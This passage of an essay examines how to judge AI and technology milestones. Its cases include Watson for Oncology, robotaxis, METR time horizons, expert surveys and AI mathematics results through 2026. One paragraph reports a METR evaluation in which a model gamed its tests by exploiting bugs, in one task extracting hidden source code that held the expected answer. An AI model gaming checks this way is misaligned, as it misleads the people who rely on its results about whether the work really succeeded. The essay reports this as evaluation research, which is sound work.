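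MD Anderson, in Houston, ran into the same problem on a larger scale. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, reports that the hospital spent more than three years and $60 million on a Watson cancer adviser before shelving it. Much of the money went to outside consultants, and an audit found violations of purchasing rules, so the technology was not the only problem. But Lynda Chin, who led the project, said that teaching a machine to read a record was "a lot harder than anyone thought", because of the acronyms, shorthand, mistakes and different writing styles. She also wanted Watson to find patterns in how patients responded to treatment. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few for that, and no network of hospitals was supplying data on more.

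IBM developed its main medical product, Watson for Oncology, through its partnership with Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. A doctor entered a patient's details and got back a list of treatments, with the recommended ones in green, alternatives in orange and the rest in red. A couple of dozen Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors decided which treatments belonged in each color. Watson searched the medical literature only to find articles that supported the recommendation, so the product's most important output did not come from the skill that had won the quiz.

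STAT's reporters watched one training session on bladder cancer, with three cancer specialists and five IBM engineers. The group soon came to the case of patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. Little evidence supported any treatment for them, but the doctors still had to choose a color. Every *Jeopardy!* clue had a known right answer, whereas the closest equivalent in this training was the preference of doctors at one hospital. The training did not use the patients' later outcomes.

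Most of the research on the product measured how often it agreed with local doctors. Agreement was as high as 96 percent for some cancers in some countries, but about 33 percent at a Danish hospital, which decided not to buy it. Because the recommendations came from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, these figures mostly measured how closely a hospital's habits resembled that hospital's. The Danish doctors thought Watson gave too much weight to American studies, and in South Korea the national insurance system didn't cover the treatment it most often recommended for breast cancer. The agreement rates also couldn't show whether patients did better.

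Medical knowledge also changes more often than the answers to old quiz clues. Mark Kris, Watson's lead trainer at the New York hospital, said that a single conference presentation had changed the treatment guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week. Watson could not keep up because people had to enter new literature and cases. After nearly six years of work, it covered seven types of cancer.

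Some hospitals found Watson useful. At one in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed its suggestions nearly all the time, and may well have given better care as a result. Doctors elsewhere said it saved them time looking up studies. But IBM had neither run a clinical trial nor let outside scientists review the product. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, defended this by asking whether anyone had ever run a randomized trial of parachutes. The comparison is weak because someone who jumps without a parachute dies, whereas most of these patients would still have seen an oncologist without Watson.

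In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics products to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying companies for that division.

The 2011 forecast was not so bad if judged by the date of the first sale. IBM began selling Watson for Oncology about three years after the match, and by 2017 more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it. But almost 11 years after the match, IBM was selling the business and had not shown that Watson made cancer patients better off. A launch date is therefore a poor measure of when a technology becomes dependable.

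### Driverless cars

Cars were driving themselves across countries long before Google began working on the technology. In July 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2 percent of the 2,849 miles while they worked the pedals. Later that year a Mercedes built by Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove more than 1,000 miles to Denmark, controlling both its steering and its speed for about 95 percent of the distance.

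A person still had to steer for 1.8 percent of the American trip, or about 51 miles. A taxi with nobody in the front seat has no one to do that, so the technology was further from finished than those figures make it sound.

The next famous demonstrations were races organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the first, in 2004, no vehicle got further than about seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a disused air base, where the cars had to obey traffic rules among other vehicles but, as in the desert, met no pedestrians. Six of the 11 cars finished, and Carnegie Mellon's won.

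Google hired several of the leading people from these races. In October 2010 it announced that its cars had covered 140,000 miles with occasional human control, the figure Kurzweil cited four months later. This was a better sign than a race because the cars drove on public roads in ordinary traffic. It was still a tiny amount of evidence about safety. If a car travels $m$ miles without a certain kind of accident, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that its true rate is below about

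$$\frac{3}{m}$$

accidents per mile. For 140,000 miles, that rules out a death more often than every 47,000 miles, which an average American driver covers in three or four years. The actual figure for American roads is about one death in 80 million miles. Matching it with the same confidence would take some 240 million miles without a death, or 1,700 times what Google had driven.

Forecasts made in the following years did not allow for this, and none of the four below came true on time. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in a taxi service by 2021, and General Motors planned a service for 2019. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

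Waymo, as Google's project is now called, opened a driverless service to the general public in a few suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. It did not do the same in San Francisco until June 2024. By April 2025 it was providing 250,000 paid rides a week. The table shows the number of years from each demonstration to these two stages of ordinary service.

| Demonstration | Years to first public service (2020) | Years to 250,000 rides a week (2025) |
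|---|---|---|
| Long-distance drives, 1995 | 25 | 30 |
| Desert race, 2005 | 15 | 20 |
| Race with traffic, 2007 | 13 | 18 |
| Google's 140,000 miles, 2010 | 10 | 15 |

The lags get shorter down the table because the end dates are fixed, so they aren't evidence that the technology was speeding up. But the length of the lag depends heavily on which signal is chosen. Two trend-spotters, one excited by the 1995 drives and the other by Google's cars, could both say they had seen the technology coming, but the first would have waited 15 years longer.

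Sceptics made mistakes too. In 2018 Brooks, whose yearly scorecard is the most careful record kept by a sceptic, expected no taxi service of this kind in a major American city before 2032, even in a restricted area.

In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas and aimed for a million by the end of the year. Baidu's service in China had reported 250,000 a week the previous autumn. By Waymo's count, its cars had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries across 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Waymo chose the baseline, but it would be hard to produce such a large difference just by choosing a favorable one. 127 million miles is still too few to be sure how the cars compare with human drivers on deaths.

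The remaining problems tend to arise in rare situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin. The same month a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but many first sent remote staff a request for confirmation. The requests piled up until cars were blocking junctions, a problem that a demonstration on a normal day would not have revealed.

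One bad failure can also end a service. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

### One success and nearly all successes

Much of this delay follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a job has $n$ steps, the machine gets each one right with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability

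$$p^n$$

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |

A machine that is right 99 percent of the time at each step completes a 100-step job only 37 percent of the time. That is enough for a demonstration if the organizers can show the best of several attempts, but a service doing 1,000 such jobs a day would fail at about 630 of them.

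Raising the success rate from 37 to 90 percent cuts the failure rate from 63 to 10 percent, and reaching 99 percent cuts it to 1 percent. Each of these improvements may take as much work as the demonstration did, since the common mistakes are fixed first and the remaining ones come from situations the builders have rarely seen. The work also produces no exciting news, because to a spectator the machine seems to be doing what it did before.

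The formula is too pessimistic about systems that notice their own mistakes. If a machine catches and repairs a share $c$ of them, the chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step falls from $1-p$ to

$$(1-p)(1-c)$$

If a person checks a system's work and catches nine mistakes in ten, 99 percent reliability becomes 99.9 percent. This is why a technology can be useful with supervision long before anyone should rely on it alone. Checking a chatbot's draft letter takes a minute, but supervising a moving car requires a driver to pay attention the whole time, which removes most of the reason for making the car driverless.

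### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

The best-known measure of how much work an AI agent can do makes the required success rate explicit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. Leaving out some statistical details, the curve is

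$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and $b$ is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A task of length $h$ gives a success rate of one half. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which the same curve reaches 80 percent.

The name "time horizon" misleads people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for two hours, because the human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and an experienced employee would often be quicker.

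Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the figures in METR's data file as of October 2026. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10.3 |
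| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

A model's 80 percent horizon, the length of task it can complete four times in five, is between a quarter and a tenth of its 50 percent horizon. Opus 4.6 had almost twice the 50 percent horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80 percent horizon, though the uncertainty intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance.

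The ratio gives a rough estimate of the lag between impressive and dependable performance. In METR's fit, the 50 percent horizon doubles about every 129 days, and the 80 percent horizon has grown at a similar rate. Mythos Preview's ratio of 5.6 is about 2.5 doublings. So if the best model can do a task half the time, the best model about ten and a half months later should be able to do it four times in five. For the other models in the table, the same calculation gives nine to 14 months.

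Most services need much more than 80 percent. On the fitted curve, the 99 percent horizon is

$$h_{99} = h_{50}\left(\frac{h_{80}}{h_{50}}\right)^{\ln 99/\ln 4}$$

which for Mythos Preview is about three and a half minutes. At the same doubling time, it would take almost three years for a task to go from 50 to 99 percent. This stretches the curve well beyond what the data can support. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. But three years is at least a sensible order of magnitude for software tasks, and much shorter than the lag for cars.

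Failures are also less random than the curve suggests. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon of just over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This helps users who can learn which tasks the model always completes, but retrying won't help with the tasks it always fails.

The horizons themselves are uncertain. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.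 The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon, because the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI systems, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

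Cheating has become the most awkward problem. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50 percent horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. For a customer, counting cheating as failure seems right, because a program that passes its tests by cheating will probably not work.

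In its November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, METR tried to measure a wider range of tasks by adding much longer ones and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Designing an evaluation, like the bladder cancer cases, has no answer key, and a time horizon measured on tasks that a computer can score is weak evidence of how well models will do on such work.

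### A test designed to predict use

The well-established way to find out whether something will help in medical practice is to try it there on randomly chosen patients. Researchers in Sweden did this for AI in breast cancer screening, with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

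Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the AI group, a program first scored every image for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the program marking suspicious areas. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers in this group and 73.8 percent in the other, with no increase in false alarms. In interim results, radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do.

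The researchers mainly wanted to know how many women would be diagnosed with cancer between one screening and the next, because those are often the dangerous cancers that screening missed. There were 12 percent fewer in the AI group. The difference could be chance, but the study met its goal of showing that AI support was no worse than the usual method.

The trial tested what Watson's quiz win left open. The images came from ordinary clinics, the radiologists were doing their normal jobs, and later diagnoses, rather than anyone's opinion, showed whether the readings were correct. The results are therefore a good forecast of what a similar clinic would get from the same program. It is less certain that fewer women will die, since some of the extra cancers found may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. The results also don't support replacing radiologists, because at least one read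 every image.

Such evidence is slow to collect. The trial began enrolling women in 2021, and the researchers had to wait about two years after each screening for cancers to appear. By the time the results came out, the program was several years old. A regulator who wants such proof for every new version will always be evaluating an old one, which is a real drawback when models improve as fast as they do now.

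### Does software shorten the lag?

Language models reached the public far faster than driverless cars. OpenAI presented GPT-3 in mid-2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A new version can reach all of them in a day, without new vehicles or a city's permission.

But Watson for Oncology was also software that hospitals could use over the internet. ChatGPT probably spread so quickly because its mistakes did little harm. A user can ignore a bad answer, and OpenAI did not have to promise that every answer would be good. Supervised use came about two and a half years after the public demonstration. The evidence from 2026 on unsupervised use is mixed.

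Epoch AI tested this on its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. The newer models in Hong's test a month later still fell short of an employee's standard. Even so, this is a big change from February, when a colleague tried to hand over some of his own tasks and AI failed all of them, although the tasks and scoring were different.

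A system that scores 65 percent saves an employee most of the work if the missing third is easy to see and fix, but it may be of little benefit if someone has to check every number to find it. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, partly because benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the largest estimate of the gap. It compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. Extending METR's measurements gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and nine minutes.

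The true gap is probably smaller. The 26.7 hours is Naam's estimate from scores on Epoch AI's capability index, not a measurement. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Some research tasks are also impossible because the idea behind them is wrong, and these count as failures however good the model is. Even so, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or close to two years at METR's rate, and it would take many impossible tasks to explain all of it.

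AI can still be very useful to people who check its work. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Anthropic's engineers can run the code their tools write, see what breaks and ask for another attempt, so most of the tools' mistakes never reach a customer.

Working alone for a whole day is harder for an agent. The ORGWorld benchmark tested 18 models on simulated nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the agent has to follow company rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the models stayed below 20 percent. If an agent completes 69.6 percent of its days and its failures on different days are independent,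 it has a 16 percent chance of getting through a five-day week without a failure.

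## Comparing a milestone with the trend and the forecasts before it

Whether 69.6 percent on ORGWorld is a high or low score for late 2026 depends on what a well-informed person would have predicted. The same goes for any milestone. Someone who was nearly certain to see it has little reason to change their forecast when it arrives, however impressive it looks.

Probability theory makes this exact. Let $F$ be a later event that someone wants to forecast, such as AI doing most research work by 2035, and let $M$ be the milestone. Then

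$$P(M)\,\big[P(F \mid M) - P(F)\big] = P(\text{not } M)\,\big[P(F) - P(F \mid \text{not } M)\big]$$

The amount the forecast would rise if the milestone arrives, times the chance that it arrives, must equal the amount the forecast would fall if the milestone doesn't arrive, times the chance that it doesn't. Otherwise the forecaster would expect their forecast to move in a particular direction, and should already have adjusted it.

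Suppose a forecaster gives $F$ a 40 percent chance and the milestone a 90 percent chance. If missing the milestone would lower the forecast for $F$ to 13 percent, reaching it should raise the forecast only to 43 percent. Now suppose the forecaster gives the milestone a 10 percent chance, and missing it would lower the forecast to 35 percent. Reaching it should then raise the forecast to 85 percent. The milestone is the same in both cases, so we can't tell how much to learn from it by its size alone. We also need a record of what people expected, either a trend line or a written forecast.

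### A five-point step on the capability index

The trend in Epoch AI's capability index is unusually well measured. Epoch fitted a straight line to the 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and found that scores rose 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra then scored 169, and Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174.

At 14 points a year, a step of five points should take

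$$\frac{5}{14} \times 12 \approx 4.3 \text{ months}$$

Artificial Analysis lists September 3 as GPT-6 Astra's release date, so the step actually took 67 days, or 2.2 months, about half the time expected from the trend.

This comparison understates the surprise, because GPT-6 Astra was already above the line.

| Model | Score | Trend that week | 90% range for a new record | Lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
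| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 | 3.7 points, or 3 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 168.0 | 164.5–174.1 | 6 points, or 5 months |

Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend line, and more than half of that lead already existed in September. The 13 models used to fit the trend were all within 2.2 points of it, so a gap of six points is unusual. Fable 5.2's score is also right at the top of Epoch AI's range, which a new record should exceed only about one time in 20. Two models in a row well above the line are decent evidence that progress has sped up, though this could still be luck.

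These figures are uncertain. Epoch AI first scored GPT-6 Astra at 166, the figure Lee used, and later at 169. The trend line uses scores from September 1, so part of the six-point lead may come from changes in the scale. The uncertainty in a single model's score is also as large as that lead. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166.

A small departure from the trend can be the start of a lasting change. Before September 2024, the record was rising by 6 points a year. OpenAI then released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. It scored 136.6, four points above the old trend line but still inside that line's 90 percent range. In December 2024, the full o1 scored 142.7, more than eight points above the line and well outside the range. Extending the old line to November 2026 would have given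 a record of about 146, which was 28 points too low.

In hindsight, the break was visible after two models and three months. But Epoch AI calculated these scores later, with benchmark results that nobody had in 2024, and a forecaster at the time would also have seen false alarms. A sensible response to Fable 5.2 is to make a forecast a few months earlier now and watch whether the next few records stay above the trend line.

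### How often technologies jump

Five months is a small lead compared with those of some older inventions. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts searched 37 technological trends for inventions that arrived far ahead of schedule. The researchers extended each trend at its past rate and calculated how many more years it would have taken to reach the new level. They called a jump large if it was worth more than 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if the data were good enough to trust.

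Ten events met both conditions. They included the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons, and a material discovered in 1987 that conducted electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than any before it. Another 53 events were smaller or less certain.

In any one decade, a typical technology is very unlikely to jump ahead by a hundred years' worth of progress. The count of ten large jumps in 37 trends makes them look more common than they are, because the researchers looked for trends in which people suspected a jump, and some of the records cover centuries. This low likelihood is a useful starting point for judging reports that a new system is a sudden, large advance.

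The criterion suits slow technologies better than fast ones, though. A sudden jump equal to one year of progress would be far too small for AI Impacts to count. On the Epoch index, that jump would be 14 points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

AlphaGo's win over Lee in March 2016 is the usual example of AI beating expectations. Two years earlier, the leading Go program, Crazy Stone, could beat strong professionals only with a four-stone head start. Its author, Rémi Coulom, told *Wired* at the time that beating a top professional on equal terms might take another ten years, so AlphaGo was about eight years ahead of his estimate.

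*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) uses one scale to rate earlier Go programs and several versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo from before its match against Lee Sedol.

| Program | Processors | Graphics chips | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| AlphaGo | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |

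With one graphics chip, AlphaGo was 252 Elo points better than Crazy Stone, enough to win about four games in five. A gain of that size is good progress for one year but not revolutionary. The other 959 points of its lead came from more hardware.

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), a blog post from shortly before the Lee match, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made the general argument that people should allow for computing power and effort before concluding that AI had suddenly sped up. The *Nature* paper had 20 authors, while Coulom had developed Crazy Stone largely alone. One would expect fast progress when a rich company puts a large team onto a problem that a few enthusiasts had worked on, even if the underlying science is advancing no faster than before.

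This adjustment can go too far. Crazy Stone could not have gained 1,200 points from 176 graphics chips, because it had no neural network to run on them. A large part of DeepMind's advance was finding a way to turn more computing into much better play. In 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Zero, used a single machine and won 100 games to 0 against the program that had played Lee, which also weakens the hardware explanation.

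Coulom's guess about when a computer would beat the champion was too late, whatever the source of the speed. But the source matters for the next forecast, because a company can put a hundred times as much computing into a neglected problem once, but it can't keep doing that every two years. Someone who treated the jump from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo as the new rate of progress would have expected far too much.

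### What researchers expected

One expert's guess is a poor record of what a field expected, so researchers have run surveys, though they have less often checked the results against what happened. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues found that most attempts to forecast AI had not been very effective, except for extrapolating chess ratings. The specialists they consulted put checking old forecasts among the field's highest priorities.

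Whether a milestone can be compared with an earlier forecast depends on how the forecasting question was worded. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey that asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of all paid human tasks AI could feasibly do. The median answers were 21.5 percent at the time, 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. The five-year date passed in 2023, but nobody keeps a count of such tasks, so people could not agree on whether the forecast was right.

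Specific milestones are easier to score. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared surveys of machine-learning researchers from 2016 and 2019. For 13 of 18 milestones, the year by which researchers as a group gave an even chance of success had moved earlier. It moved by 29.3 years for matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard American mathematics contest for undergraduates, by 24.7 years for writing a *New York Times* bestseller, and by 11.9 years for routinely proving theorems good enough for top journals.

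These shifts are more striking because the 2019 question was stricter. That year the researchers estimated when somebody would reach the milestone and announce it, whereas in 2016 they had estimated when a well-funded laboratory could reach it within a year if it tried.

The samples were small, however, and opinions varied widely. Only three of the changes were statistically significant, and only on one of the two tests that Zhang and colleagues used. In 2019, 22 researchers estimated how many years it would take for AI to have an even chance of matching the best Putnam students. The median answer was 12.5 years but the mean was 49, because at least one person answered 400. Another researcher estimated that it would take 60,000 years for AI to have a 90 percent chance of routinely proving publishable theorems.

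By the time Zhang and colleagues published, they could compare a few forecasts with events.

| Milestone | Even chance by, 2016 survey | Even chance by, 2019 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat top poker players | Mid-2021 | Not asked | July 2019 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Late 2033 | 2024 | March 2020 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | Mid-2020 | Late 2022 | Not yet by June 2022 |

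The Atari result came more than 13 years before the date forecast in the 2016 survey. Even the 2019 group, answering about six months before the announcement, didn't expect it until 2024. Yet Angry Birds, the milestone both groups had expected first, was still unmet. Forecasting when a milestone will be reached partly means forecasting who will try to reach it, and no large company had made a serious attempt at Angry Birds. Most of the teams entering that contest came from universities.

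Over the whole list, the errors largely canceled out. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would fall by January 2022, with a range of one to seven, and two did. In a later check, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), Patrick Levermore judged that ten milestones had fallen by early 2023, against nine expected. Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

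$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the researchers gave milestone $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Moving all their dates earlier or later by a factor of 1.5 would have made the score worse, so as a group they had the overall pace about right. But their predictions of which milestones would be reached were only slightly better than answering 50 percent every time.

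The researchers also seem not to have connected the milestones with their views on human-level AI. Between 2016 and 2019 they came to expect most of the milestones sooner, but the date by which they gave human-level AI an even chance moved only from 2058 to 2060. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between forecasts for milestones, such as a bestselling AI novel, and forecasts for human-level AI. Perhaps the researchers thought, like the critics of first steps, that the milestones did not lead toward human-level AI.

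Researchers' forecasts of AI progress moved earlier after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Since a similar survey a year earlier, forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks had moved closer, and the date by which researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task had moved from 2060 to 2047. The passage of one year does not explain a 13-year shift, so the researchers had seen something they had not expected.

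### Mathematics from the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the best field for comparing forecasts with results over several years, because a proof is either right or wrong and many people wrote down what they expected.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, became a popular target. Contestants have four and a half hours to attempt three problems on each of two days. In 2021 and 2022 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky used the contest to test a disagreement. Christiano expected AI to advance fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thought sudden leaps more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

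| Forecaster | Chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% |
| Christiano | 8% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% |

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Everyone in the table had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it about seven times the probability that the superforecasters had. Someone who had trusted the two equally beforehand should then have given Yudkowsky's view of AI mathematics about seven times as much weight as theirs, at least until the next test.

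How surprising the gold was also depended on when a person had last revised their forecast. A year earlier, DeepMind's AlphaProof and its geometry program had won silver with 28 points, one short of gold, which gave forecasters good reason to expect gold in 2025. The 2024 result was the bigger surprise, and a forecaster who had adjusted to it then should have changed little in July 2025.

How the systems worked was more informative than the extra seven points. In 2024, people translated the problems into a formal language for the computer, which worked for up to three days on one of them. In 2025, both companies used language models that read the problems in English and wrote proofs within the contest's time limit. An observer could rightly infer that general-purpose reasoning models were overtaking specialized systems, and could fairly expect publicly available models to catch up soon, though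 the best one tested by the website MathArena scored only 13 points on the same problems, too few for a bronze medal.

An observer in July 2025 had much weaker grounds for predicting that AI would soon solve famous open problems. Olympiad problems have known solutions, and their setters design them so that a talented teenager can solve them in an afternoon. The observer could have tried to allow for this difference by extending METR's trend in time horizons. A contestant has an hour and a half per problem, while a research problem might take a good mathematician a year, or about 1,500 hours. That is 1,000 times as long, or ten doublings. At METR's rate of one doubling every 129 days for software tasks, ten doublings would take three and a half years, which gives a date around the beginning of 2029.

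Progress was much faster than this forecast, which would have seemed bold in 2025. Doubts grew that October, when OpenAI staff announced solutions to supposedly open Erdős problems, but the solutions were already in the literature.

- In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.
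- By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomial equations can be run backward, is false in three or more dimensions.
- On October 26 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.
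- In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out.

The first two results fit the slow forecast better than they seem to, because METR's 50 percent horizon does not account for repeated attempts. A model with only a 0.3 percent chance of solving each of 1,000 open problems has a 95 percent chance of solving at least one, and its developer can announce just the successes. The Jacobian counterexample was also unusually well suited to a computer. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that it is extremely quick to check, though a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find it.

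Selection explains the autumn results much less well. Yang–Mills theory and the Riemann hypothesis were among the seven Millennium Prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000, only six of which were still open, so nobody picked them after the fact because an AI had solved them. In the 2023 survey, researchers had estimated that it would take more than 20 years for AI to have an even chance of solving such a problem.

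The Yang–Mills proof covers only half of its prize problem. It leaves open the "mass gap", a claim about the lightest possible particle in the theory. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests. Brundage's point about effort applies here too, because a forecaster needs to know where people had left off to judge how far the AI got, and headlines about solved problems rarely include that.

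It was not foolish to expect less in July 2025, because the olympiad gold was compatible both with AI solving open problems in 2026 and with a long wait. It would have been a mistake, though, to treat the 2029 forecast as settled and keep it after May 2026. A four-year forecast needs a large revision when the result arrives more than two years early. Each later result should have moved the forecast less because it was less surprising. The exception is the Riemann hypothesis, which even people who had followed the whole year might not have expected by November.

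### Who came closest

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

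Todd was more bullish than most but still underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of exceptionally hard problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Todd predicted a best score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September.

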